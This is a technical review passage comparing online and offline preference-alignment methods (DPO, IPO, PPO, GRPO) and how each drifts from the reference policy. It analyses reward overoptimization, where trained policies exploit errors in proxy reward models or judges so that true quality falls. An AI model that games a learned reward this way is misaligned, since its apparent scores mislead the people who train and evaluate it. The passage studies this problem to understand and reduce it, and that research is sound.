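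*REBEL* lists 53 tokens as both the minimum and maximum length of a generated summary, so differences in length should explain little of DPO's higher KL. It also lists a sampling temperature of 0.1, at which a model almost always picks its most likely next token. If the KL estimates used these samples, they reflect each policy's most likely summaries and could differ considerably from the KL of the full policy.

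At 1.4 billion parameters, iterative DPO closed half of the win-rate gap between offline DPO and PPO at nearly the same KL. It kept DPO's logistic loss but trained on fresh responses labeled by the reward model and added a KL penalty. It also measured each update against the previous policy rather than the fixed reference policy used in offline DPO. This suggests that much of the gap came from something other than DPO's logistic loss, but the experiment changed too many things at once to identify the cause.

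These results contradict the 2023 summarization result, in which DPO beat PPO on the same dataset, also with GPT-4 as judge. The two studies used different models and PPO code, and Rafailov and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.5 for summarization, ten times the value in *REBEL*. A smaller β allows more drift from the reference policy, so the DPO runs in *REBEL* may have trained past their best point. Evaluating earlier checkpoints from those runs would show whether they did.

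### A frontier for PPO and online DPO

Wu and colleagues also plotted KL frontiers for PPO and a method they call DPO. Their method is online direct alignment, so the results don't apply directly to DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

The frontiers also have the proxy's score on the vertical axis, not a gold measure, so a policy could move steadily up the plot while its responses got worse.

Within those limits, the results show that the efficiency ranking from the sentiment experiment doesn't hold everywhere. Wu and colleagues found that online DPO reached higher rewards than PPO but used KL less efficiently. In dialogue, they compared the checkpoints with the highest proxy reward, without matching their KL. Online DPO scored −0.298 at 12.0 nats and PPO scored −0.613 at 7.0 nats, while the reference policy scored −1.195.

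Response length affects this comparison too. PPO's responses averaged 109 tokens and online DPO's averaged 89. Online DPO used about 1.7 times as much KL as PPO per response, but more than twice as much per token.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that DPO is less efficient because it moves the policy toward a final target, while PPO aims for an improvement at every update. DPO's intermediate policies may therefore offer a poor trade-off between reward and KL. If this is right, a frontier that includes many intermediate checkpoints could make DPO look worse than a frontier built from finished runs would. Including them can't always put DPO behind, since the sentiment experiment also used intermediate checkpoints and DPO did better than PPO.

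One result from this study uses GPT-4 as a separate measure of quality. The paper's own method, P3O, updates the policy on the difference in reward between two responses. Its best dialogue checkpoint had almost the same proxy reward as online DPO's, with a KL of 9.8 nats instead of 12.0. In head-to-head comparisons, online DPO's response won 49.5% of the time when scored by the reward model and 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. Online DPO's extra KL may have reduced quality in ways the proxy reward didn't capture. But the gap is small, and both methods trained on fresh samples.

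### The decline within direct alignment

The clearest evidence that offline methods decline comes from a 2024 summarization study by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each loss, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 human-labeled pairs, and the researchers also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

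The win rate rose with KL and then fell under every loss. In the least restrained runs, it began to fall after about 23,000 pairs, while KL kept growing.

How much quality declined depended on both the loss and model size. IPO reached lower KL than the other losses at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, as its squared loss would suggest. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted much further from the reference policy than the larger ones at the same settings, and their quality began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had better trade-offs between quality and KL, and their quality declined less.

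In direct alignment, the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so the effect of size could come from a better implicit reward, a better ability to write summaries, or both. Gao and colleagues could separate these effects because they varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against an estimate of forward KL, and quality again rose and then fell, so the decline doesn't depend on measuring drift with reverse KL. To make the estimate, they measured how much less probable held-out preferred responses were under the trained policy than under the reference policy. They used these responses in place of samples from the reference policy because they had fine-tuned that policy to produce similar responses.

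A developer could not have used the usual training statistics to find where quality peaked, because those statistics can keep improving after quality begins to fall. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting the preferred response was closely related to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relation, but it came entirely from differences in model size. Among policies of the same size, those that ranked the pairs more accurately didn't reliably write better summaries.

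Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on the dialogue dataset from the 2023 paper, so the pattern isn't specific to one model family or task. They trace the problem to the small number of preference pairs relative to all possible responses. Many policies fit the pairs equally well, and some favor responses that aren't in the data.

Since none of these runs used reinforcement learning, the study can't show whether PPO or offline direct alignment loses more quality at the same KL.

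### Why curves from separate studies can't be ranked

Gao's formula for PPO also fits the direct alignment results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the curves, so comparing how fast they fall on one plot would be misleading.

| | Gao and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | PPO | DPO, IPO and SLiC |
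| Task | Following instructions | Summarizing Reddit posts |
| Policy | GPT-3, mostly 1.2 billion parameters | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Source of labels | The gold model | People |
| Gold measure | Score from a reward model | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
| Unit | Standard deviations above the reference policy's average | Percentage of comparisons won |

The units alone prevent a direct comparison. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it compresses differences between very good policies, and the same loss of quality can look steep or almost flat depending on where the policy started. If the Bradley-Terry model describes GPT-4's choices, a policy whose advantage over the human-written summary falls from 0.5 to −0.5 units of reward sees its win rate drop from 62% to 38%. If the advantage falls from 4 to 3, the win rate drops only from 98% to 95%.

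The curves also start at different values. Gao's start at zero, while a win rate against human-written summaries starts well above zero. In *REBEL*, the starting win rates were 25% and 28% for the two smaller reference policies. The fitted constants a and b therefore mean different things in the two studies.

Some of the decline measured in the direct alignment study could come from disagreement between the people who labeled the training pairs and GPT-4, which judged the results. Where the two differ, a policy could win less often by learning exactly what the labelers wanted. Gao's experiment did not have this source of disagreement because the gold model labeled the training pairs, so a perfect proxy would have agreed completely with the gold measure.

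The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries with PPO's. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. Human volunteers chose DPO's 58% of the time. PPO won under the simpler prompt, apparently because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

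Studies can disagree about how model size affects drift from the reference policy even when they use the same task and model family. *REBEL* and the 2024 direct alignment study by Rafailov and colleagues both trained Pythia models with DPO on TL;DR and used GPT-4 as the judge. In *REBEL*, the larger DPO model drifted more than twice as far as the smaller one, but Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest models drifted furthest.

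Differences in the settings could account for this. The learning rate in *REBEL* was six times as high as in the 2024 study, and its summaries had 53 tokens, while the 2024 study allowed up to 512. The two groups also sampled at different temperatures and used different versions of GPT-4. If the PPO result from *REBEL* were plotted on the 2024 DPO curves, the effects of these settings could not be separated from the difference between PPO and DPO.

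The good fit of Gao's formula doesn't help rank the methods either. It is evidence that the decline has a similar shape in both studies, but the formula can't represent one method falling more steeply than the other relative to its own peak.

The KL at which quality peaks is easier to compare, because it depends only on the ratio of a to b. Changing the unit of the gold score multiplies both constants by the same number and leaves the peak where it was. But the peak moves with the amount of preference data, the size of the models and the length of the responses. A peak at a lower KL for DPO than for PPO would be evidence about the methods only if all three were the same for both.

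## Does offline training degrade more when the loss function is held fixed?

Tang and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline alignment using the same preference data, model sizes, gold measure and loss (IPO). In both cases, quality rose and then fell as KL increased, and the online policies were generally better at the same KL.

That outcome wasn't obvious in advance. Online training has a clear advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning because it has access to the true reward. Here the online labels came from a model trained on the same pairs that the offline policies used, so the fresh samples carried no new information about true preference. If label errors are the main limit on both methods, there is little reason to expect a large gap between them.

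### One loss, two sources of responses

The experiment follows Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. It uses four public datasets of human preferences: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For each dataset, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, then used this "golden" model to relabel every pair of responses.

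For the offline runs, the researchers trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online runs, they trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy chose the winner, and the policy was trained on the labeled pair. At the default settings of 4,000 steps and 32 pairs per step, an online run used 128,000 new pairs.

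IPO's squared loss pulls βρ toward a fixed target, 1/2 in this study, where ρ is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. At the default β of 0.1, the loss on a pair is zero when ρ is 5, so the policy then favors the winner over the loser about 150 times as strongly as the reference policy does. At β = 1, that factor is about 1.6.

The proxy takes a prompt and both responses as input and estimates the probability that the first response is better. Such a model can learn to favor whichever response comes first, and Tang and colleagues found that online training easily exploited what remained of this bias. They therefore ran the proxy on each pair in both orders and compared the two outputs to choose a winner.

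The reference policy was trained by supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and rejected responses from all four datasets. Its outputs therefore resemble the responses in the datasets, which is close to the best case for offline training.

Tang and colleagues measured quality by comparing each policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, using the golden model to pick the winners. They trained the opponent with the online algorithm, but with labels from the golden model instead of the proxy, and meant it to be very hard to beat.

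### Higher at equal KL, with a higher peak

Online training reached a higher peak than offline training on all four datasets, even though the offline curves pooled runs from a hyperparameter sweep and the online curves used a single configuration. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena.

Tang and colleagues describe the overall gap as statistically significant. With 2,048 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the choice of prompts could explain only small gaps. Variation between training runs is a separate source of error and may be larger. In a side experiment, losing one or two batches of data made two otherwise identical runs diverge drastically.

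Offline training degraded more in the sense that it had a lower gold score at a given KL. Tang and colleagues don't report the KL at which each method peaked or how fast its quality fell afterwards, so their written results don't establish whether offline training also peaked earlier or fell more steeply.

Later papers have nevertheless cited the study for the stronger claim. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, summarize it as showing a "larger degree of degradation" for offline methods. But online training can have a higher win rate throughout, and a higher peak, and still decline more from that peak. Suppose the reference policy beats the opponent 10% of the time. Offline training raises this to 30% before it falls to 20%, while online training raises it to 50% before it falls to 35% at the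 same KL. Online training is ahead throughout but has lost 15 points from its peak, against 10 for offline training. It has, however, lost a smaller share of its gain over the reference policy, 38% against 50%.

The strong opponent makes slopes even harder to compare, because win rates compress differences between policies much weaker than the opponent. The same loss of quality therefore lowers the weaker policy's win rate by less, so offline curves could look flatter than online ones for reasons unrelated to overoptimization. Converting the win rates to differences in reward would correct for this if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

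### Better at ranking, worse at writing

The gap may arise because the proxy ranks responses more accurately than an offline policy does. A policy trained with IPO can also be used to rank a pair of responses, according to which one has gained more probability relative to the reference policy. Tang and colleagues found that proxies reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies reached about 60% to 70% on the preference dataset.

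The proxy was also the most accurate at labeling the pairs that appeared during an online run, though its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the online policies eventually got worse partly because they kept learning from the proxy's labels as those labels became less reliable.

A policy's accuracy at ranking responses did not predict how well it wrote them. Online policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly less than half the time and still wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy and win rate had almost no correlation. This analysis used only one run per method, but its result matches what Rafailov and colleagues found across many DPO and SLiC runs on summaries.

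The probabilities of the training responses help explain the mismatch. In every experiment, the winning responses in the dataset became less likely as training went on, and the drop was steepest for offline training. IPO allows this because its loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. For example, if the winner falls to 1/10 of its original probability and the loser to about 1/1,500, the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 150, and at β = 0.1 the loss on this pair is essentially zero. The probability taken from both must go to other responses, and the pair's label provides no information about their quality.

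*Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that DPO's loss can also improve while the win rate falls. In online training, a response that becomes likely will probably appear in the next batch, where the proxy can give it a low score.

In principle, offline IPO can improve a policy with little drift. With unlimited pairs from the reference policy and labels that follow a consistent ranking, the ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(p/β), where p is the share of reference responses that the response beats. At β = 0.1, this solution is only 1.3 nats from the reference policy and beats it 90% of the time. Even at β = 0.01, the distance stays below 5 nats. Tang and colleagues recorded offline IPO runs on summaries at around 30 nats in their earlier paper on the general family of losses, so most of that drift can't be a move toward the ideal solution.

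Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to direct alignment's squared penalty on drift, which acts like a KL penalty only when computed on the policy's own samples. On samples from the reference policy, its gradient has an extra term that lowers the probability of the sampled responses, both preferred and rejected. A penalty meant to limit drift can therefore push probability toward responses outside the data, and this effect grows with the forward KL between the two policies. In a toy problem with four possible answers, the penalty's gradient could partly oppose the KL gradient when β was small.

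None of the policies in the 2024 comparison came close to the theoretical optimum. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy should rank any two of its own responses correctly. Tang and colleagues found that their policies, including the online ones, did no better than chance at this. The proof that the two pipelines share an optimum is therefore little help in understanding these runs.

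### A non-contrastive loss and larger policies

The fall in the winners' probability raises the possibility that contrastive losses, which compare a winner with a loser, cause the gap. Tang and colleagues tested this with a "best-of-2" loss, which raises the probability of the winning response and ignores the loser. Online training kept its advantage on two of the three tasks they discuss. On the third, Chat Arena, the two curves were close and offline training did slightly better at high KL. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning responses may be enough for that dataset.

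A gap between online and offline training under this loss is only weak evidence of overoptimization, because offline best-of-2 can improve the policy only a little even with perfect labels. If the reference policy wrote every pair, a policy that imitates the winners perfectly will write like the better of two reference responses, which beats a single reference response two times in three. Further training on the same pairs can't improve on that. By the best-of-n formula, this ideal policy is at most 0.19 nats from the reference policy, and any drift beyond that is wasted or harmful. An online policy draws its next pairs from itself, so a second perfect round gives the best of four reference responses, and a third gives the best of eight, which beats a single reference response eight times in nine.

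Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, in case 770 million were too few for offline training to work well. They left the proxy at its original size. Peak quality rose, but overoptimization remained, and it began at a similar KL for the 770-million and 3-billion-parameter policies. Each size has its own reference policy, so that similarity is only approximate.

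The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the policies got larger. At 3 billion parameters, the two performed about equally on Chat Arena. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps to save computation, which could also have affected the gap. Tang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gap would keep shrinking or level off. They expect a larger proxy to widen it again, since better labels would raise the online peak, but did not test this.

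A contrastive loss other than IPO would probably have given much the same offline curves. In their earlier paper, Tang and colleagues trained policies offline on golden labels for the summarization task, using DPO, IPO, SLiC and several other losses. With every loss, performance rose and then fell as KL increased, peaking at a similar height and a similar KL, although the best β differed. Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to overoptimization, but they compared the losses at the same β. Much of IPO's advantage may disappear when β is tuned for each loss. These experiments were all offline, so they don't show whether online DPO and online IPO have similar curves.

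### From online IPO to PPO

Tang and colleagues did not run PPO in their 2024 comparison because PPO has no natural offline form. They add that IPO avoids the complications of training a network to estimate expected scores. They expect some of their findings to apply to other algorithms.

Other papers blur the distinction. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) cites the study as evidence that "online methods, such as PPO, consistently outperform offline methods like DPO", but the experiment included neither PPO nor DPO.

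Some independent evidence supports extending the result. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. It tested both on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions. Online DPO, GRPO and "semi-online" versions, which refresh the sampling model only occasionally, performed about equally well and strongly outperformed offline training. If that holds for PPO, the choice of loss matters less than the use of fresh samples.

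PPO may still have an advantage beyond training online. According to *Humanline* (2025), which reviews earlier comparisons, online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. Results from online IPO might similarly understate what PPO can achieve. These comparisons concern final performance, so they don't establish how well PPO would perform at a given KL.

Even with the loss fixed, Tang and colleagues' two methods differed in more than the source of the responses. Online training used an additional model that takes both responses as input and predicts which is better. An offline policy has to represent the same preference through the probability it gives to every token of each response, which Tang and colleagues suspect is harder. They note that a reward model that scores one response at a time would have made the comparison more closely controlled. The labels also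 differed. Offline policies learned from the golden model's choices, which are correct by definition in this experiment, while online policies learned from the proxy's imperfect predictions. Offline training still performed worse, even though its more accurate labels should have helped it.

Two features of the evaluation could have favored online training. The golden model and the proxy are both T5 preference models with similar training, so they may share errors. A policy that exploited a shared error would raise its gold score without producing better responses. The opponent was also trained with the online algorithm. This would matter if the golden model's preferences were inconsistent in a way that made a policy's win rate depend on its opponent's style. A second opponent and an unrelated judge would test both concerns.

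The evaluation used prompts from the training data, so it doesn't show how either method would do on new prompts. The offline policies had trained on a particular pair of responses to each prompt, and memorizing those responses could have helped or hurt their results. The T5 models were a generation behind when the study appeared, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might change some of the conclusions.

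### Later comparisons of online and offline training

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), the closest later replication, removes several of these differences. It compares online and offline DPO on the TL;DR summarization data, with the same reference policy, preference pairs, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. The reward model for the online runs started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy, with a single linear layer added to produce a score, so the result can't be explained by a reward model with a more powerful architecture than the policy. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judged the summaries.

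Online DPO won consistently across three random seeds. The researchers also continued training a finished offline DPO policy in two ways. A round of online DPO improved the policy further and gave a better result than a second pass of offline DPO. The online round used a reward model trained on the original preference pairs, so it required no new human labels.

This is good evidence that fresh samples help even when the loss and the human data stay the same. But the runs were matched on gradient steps, and equal steps don't guarantee equal KL. Online DPO may have moved further from the reference policy, or less far, to reach its higher win rate.

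*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) provides more direct evidence on stability because it varies β, the strength of the restraint on drift. It compares offline DPO with online GRPO at four values of β from 0 to 1, on a task where the model's output has to follow a fixed format, and measures how often the output is valid on prompts unlike those in training. Offline DPO failed when β was low, while GRPO remained stable.

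The explanation given there is that offline DPO adjusts the two responses in each pair and leaves every other response unsupervised. This matches the fall in the probability of preferred responses that Tang and colleagues observed. GRPO received a reward of −1 whenever its output broke the format, so it could correct the error immediately. But the comparison changed both the loss and the source of the responses, and a fixed rule, not a learned reward model, detected the format errors.

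## Does the gap come from where the training responses come from?

Online IPO beat offline IPO at equal KL, but its training pairs differed from the offline pairs in the source of their responses, in their labels, and in whether they changed with the policy. Tang and colleagues separated these differences by saving every batch from an online run and training new policies on the saved pairs. The saved pairs kept the proxy's labels, so the new policies learned from the same responses and labels as the online policy.

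### Replaying and shuffling an online run

If offline training uses the batches saved from the online run in their original order, it should repeat that run. Both runs start from the same reference policy, so the first batch produces the same update in each. The policy that trains on the second batch is therefore identical to the one that generated it, and the same holds for every later batch. The training losses matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run. They drifted apart slowly, which Tang and colleagues attribute to numerical randomness in the hardware. The final policies performed about equally well.

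Training on data fixed in advance therefore does no harm if each batch matches the policy being trained on it. Developers can't make use of this, because the data exist only after someone has completed the online run.

Shuffling the batches breaks the match and changes nothing else. Tang and colleagues trained on the shuffled data with several learning rates and values of β. Overall, this worked little better than ordinary offline training and was still significantly worse than online training at the same KL.

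The shuffled runs provide the cleanest evidence in the study about sampling. They had the same prompts, responses, labels and loss as the online run, so none of these can explain why they did worse. The online policy's advantage therefore can't come only from having seen a wider variety of responses.

One plausible reason order matters is that training can satisfy a contrastive loss while barely changing what the policy writes. Suppose an early batch of the shuffled data contains two responses that only the finished online policy would write, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, IPO's target is a 150-fold change in the ratio of their probabilities. Training can reach it by making the losing response 150 times less likely, which has almost no effect on the policy's output because that response was already rare. In an online run, the policy currently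 produces both responses, so the same change in their ratio alters its behavior.

The shuffled data did much better in three cases:

- On Chat Arena, shuffled training came much closer to online training.
- With the best-of-2 loss, which imitates the winner and ignores the loser, shuffled training roughly matched online training over the range of KL that the runs covered.
- With larger policies, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks, and faster than the gap between ordinary offline and online training.

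The best-of-2 result makes sense because an imitation loss benefits from good examples in any order. Many of the saved winners came from policies much better than the reference policy, so a policy that imitates them can do much better than the best of two reference responses. For this loss, the choice of responses seems to matter more than when the policy trains on them.

Tang and colleagues also shuffled the data to different degrees. With a little shuffling, the curve of win rate against KL stayed close to the online curve. Performance at a given KL dropped only when the shuffling was extensive, so the pairs don't need to come from the exact current policy.

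### Pairs from stronger policies

Shuffling the data also moves some of the poor responses from early in the online run to near the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. If poor responses were the problem, training on pairs written entirely by a strong policy should fix it. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated new datasets from online policies at different stages of training and used the golden model to choose the winner of each pair.

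| Authors of each pair | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, similar to the reference policy's own responses | Hard to beat |
| Reference policy and online policy after 800 steps | Better than pairs from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies; no clear winner against the original pairs |
| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | No better than pairs from the 4,000-step policy alone |
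| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Slightly better than the reference policy, with low win rates throughout |

The policy after 4,000 steps was very good, yet offline training on its responses barely improved on the reference policy. This contradicts the usual theory, which predicts that offline training improves on the policy that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data could include any response, while a trained policy produces only a narrow range of them.

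A larger difference in quality within each pair didn't help either. Having at least one response from the reference policy did help, as it made the pairs match the policy at the start of training. But both responses in the original pairs already matched the reference policy, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on them, and offline training on those pairs still fell behind online training. Data close to the reference policy help at the start of training, but the policy then moves away from them.

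These results matter for developers who reuse public preference data, because pairs written by a much stronger chatbot resemble the last row of the table no matter how good the responses are.

### How old can the samples be?

A policy can train on samples from an earlier version of itself, which gives a range of options between fully online and fully offline training. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the age of the samples for PPO and other methods. They wanted to speed up training, since a system that generates new responses while it trains on older ones wastes less computing time.

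The experiment used a gold-model design on the TL;DR summarization task. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model relabeled the human preference pairs, and a smaller reward model learned from those labels. The policy, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, trained for 256 updates on about 130,000 samples. In each round it generated N mini-batches and made one update on each. With N = 1, every sample came from the current policy. With N = 64, the policy generated samples only four times, and the last mini-batch of each round was 63 updates old.

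PPO's win rate under the gold model fell as N increased, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. But when the PPO runs had drifted equally far from the reference policy, their win rates were roughly the same. Training on old samples just made PPO drift more slowly.

That result complicates the sampling explanation. If stale samples caused more degradation at equal KL, the curves for large N should lie below the curve for N = 1. PPO's clipping may explain why they don't. It limits how far a batch of old samples can move the policy, which limits both improvement and degradation. Offline DPO has no such limit. A slow run may also stop before its peak, in which case we can't tell from it whether stale samples would make the later decline worse.

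Noukhovitch and colleagues also measured drift indirectly, using the reference policy's perplexity on the trained policy's summaries, which is high when the reference policy gives those summaries low probability. KL depends on both this perplexity and the trained policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. Suppose both policies initially give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the trained policy then learns to output only the first token, the perplexity stays at 2, but the KL rises from 0 to 0.69 nats. Two runs with the same perplexity could therefore have different KLs if one run's responses were less varied.

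Old samples affected other losses differently. The researchers tested PPO, online DPO, best-of-2 and RLOO. RLOO is a simpler reinforcement learning method that compares each response with other samples instead of training a network to estimate expected scores. PPO did best with fresh samples, but its performance and RLOO's dropped sharply as the samples aged. Online DPO was the most robust. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate at lower drift, and it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64.

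Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO is robust because of its contrastive loss, rather than because it trains on two responses per prompt while PPO trains on one. Best-of-2 also samples two responses, and it was not very robust.

This seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment, where best-of-2 still worked well and the contrastive loss did not. The results may differ because shuffled data include responses from later policies, which are better than the one in training and so useful to imitate. Old samples come only from earlier and usually weaker policies, so imitating them limits the policy's improvement. A contrastive loss can still learn which features to favor by comparing two weak responses, as long as the policy continues to produce responses like them.

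Larger policies were less sensitive to old samples. At 410 million parameters, the online DPO runs with N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best results, while at 2.8 billion even the run with N = 64 ended close to them. Enlarging the reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift, but did not make training less sensitive to old samples. Errors in the proxy and a mismatch between policy and samples therefore seem to be separate problems, and a better reward model addresses only the first.

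Training on each sample more than once did shift the curve. With two or three updates per mini-batch, the smaller online DPO policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of samples, but policies of every size drifted further to reach a given win rate. Sampling four summaries per prompt and training on only the best and worst also increased the drift at a given win rate, though training took about half as long. The four summaries were about as fresh as those in the standard setup, so old samples aren't the only cause of extra drift at the same win rate.

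Training on samples that are one step old does not appear to hurt performance. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 chatbot with 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with human-written ones. With online DPO, the chatbot's answers won 57.2% of the time, whether the samples were fresh or one step old. With PPO, they won 53.0% of the time with fresh samples and 52.6% with one-step-old ones.

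How much older samples hurt performance also depends on the training objective. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) used an objective designed for samples from other policies. On TL;DR, it matched or exceeded the frontier of online DPO runs that used increasingly old samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method that can reuse old samples performed as well as or better than GRPO on competition mathematics and code. A program can check the answers to those tasks, so this result is only weak evidence about exploiting a learned reward model.

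### How often must the sampling policy be refreshed?

Lanchantin and colleagues extended the range to offline training. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used one copy of the model to generate responses and another to train. In separate runs, they updated the generating copy with the trained weights every 1, 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never.

In the offline runs, the starting model wrote every response, which is the standard case for DPO. The same answer checker or reward model labeled the responses in every run on a given task. So neither responses unfamiliar to the model nor different labels can explain the results below. Math500 scores are percentages of correct answers. GPT-4o judged the other two benchmarks, which test how well models follow open-ended instructions.

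| Method and refresh interval | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never (offline) | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step (online) | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. The differences among the refreshed DPO runs were close to the standard errors of 1.1 to 1.2 points. On open-ended instructions, refreshing every 10 steps recovered most of the benefit on AlpacaEval but less than half of it on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable on these instructions, perhaps because the training set had only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in about 32 steps.

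These results fit the experiments on partial shuffling and on aging samples. Quality drops most when the sampling policy never changes, and updating it occasionally recovers much of the lost quality.

The table doesn't compare the runs at equal KL because Lanchantin and colleagues did not report that comparison. In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online runs updated both the sampling policy and the reference policy in the DPO loss, while the offline run kept the reference policy fixed. Each reference update let the policy drift further from the starting model at the same β, so some of the improvement could come from a larger KL budget. The instruction-following runs all kept the reference policy fixed, and the gap there was even larger on both benchmarks.

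Fresh samples didn't prevent other kinds of damage. When online DPO trained only on open-ended instructions, the model's Math500 score dropped from 47.4% to 35.0%. The offline run may have lost less, but Lanchantin and colleagues don't report a mathematics score for it. In the mathematics runs, online DPO was also more likely to collapse into very short responses if the reference policy stayed fixed, and its validation reward fell when responses collapsed.

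*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) plots gold reward against KL for offline DPO and for a version that adds newly sampled pairs in several rounds. The iterated version had the better frontier, even though offline DPO had more offline pairs than the iterated version used in its first round.

Each plotted curve ends at the highest gold reward its method reached, so the curves show that iterated DPO gained more gold reward for its KL, but not which method declined faster after its peak. New rounds can also bring new labels. If those labels contain information about true quality that the original pairs lacked, some of the benefit comes from that information rather than from the fresh responses.

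### Reweighting as a test of the cause

A more direct test would keep the offline pairs and correct statistically for the fact that the wrong policy wrote them. Nguyen and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They multiply the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If each response in a pair has become twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of 4, because the current policy would produce it four times as often. If each has become half as likely, the weight is 1/4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weighted offline loss equals the online DPO loss on average if the reference policy wrote the responses and the two policies can produce the same set of responses.

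In their toy problem, correcting with the weights also kept the gradient of the squared penalty on drift closely aligned with the gradient of the true KL at every β from 0.05 to 1.

On language models, Nguyen and colleagues report that reweighting reduced overoptimization, especially when regularization was weak, and that it beat other remedies. The sampling explanation predicts the largest benefit under weak regularization, because the policy then moves furthest from the one that generated its data. Reweighting leaves the responses and labels unchanged, so its success suggests that the mismatch between the two policies was at least partly responsible for the overoptimization.

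The correction may instead work like early stopping, by reducing how far the policy moves. Offline training tends to make both responses in a pair less likely. If the winner falls to 1/10 of its original probability and the loser to 1/1,500, the pair has a weight of 1/15,000 and contributes almost nothing to training. A smaller decline over the course of training would fit either explanation, so ruling out early stopping requires showing that the weighted policy scores higher than the unweighted one *at the same KL*.

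A failed correction would be hard to interpret too, because importance weights vary more widely as policies move apart. If a policy gives every token of two 50-token responses 0.1 nats more log-probability than the reference policy does, the pair's weight is about 22,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that when samples come from an older policy, a few responses can dominate the updates in REINFORCE and GRPO. They measure this with the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. If 99 samples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4.

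Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights to control this. (The formula in their paper takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but a cap requires the smaller.) Capping makes training more stable, but the corrected loss no longer matches the online loss exactly. Reweighting also can't add responses to the dataset, so if the policy starts to write something bad that appears in none of the pairs, reweighting can't penalize it directly.

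### What remains when both methods sample afresh

If PPO and offline DPO differed only because PPO trains on fresh samples, online DPO should match PPO, since it trains on fresh samples too. In *REBEL*, iterative DPO, a form of online DPO, closed only half of the win-rate gap between offline DPO and PPO at nearly equal KL. At 2.8 billion parameters, it closed about 69% of the gap, but offline DPO's KL was much higher in that comparison.

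In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO closed 76% of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard, and did slightly better than GRPO on AlpacaEval and Math500. Most of the usual difference in final quality between reinforcement learning and offline DPO therefore comes from using fresh rather than fixed samples. It is much less certain how much of the gap at equal KL has the same cause, because the estimate of one half comes from a single setting and iterative DPO in *REBEL* changed more than the samples.

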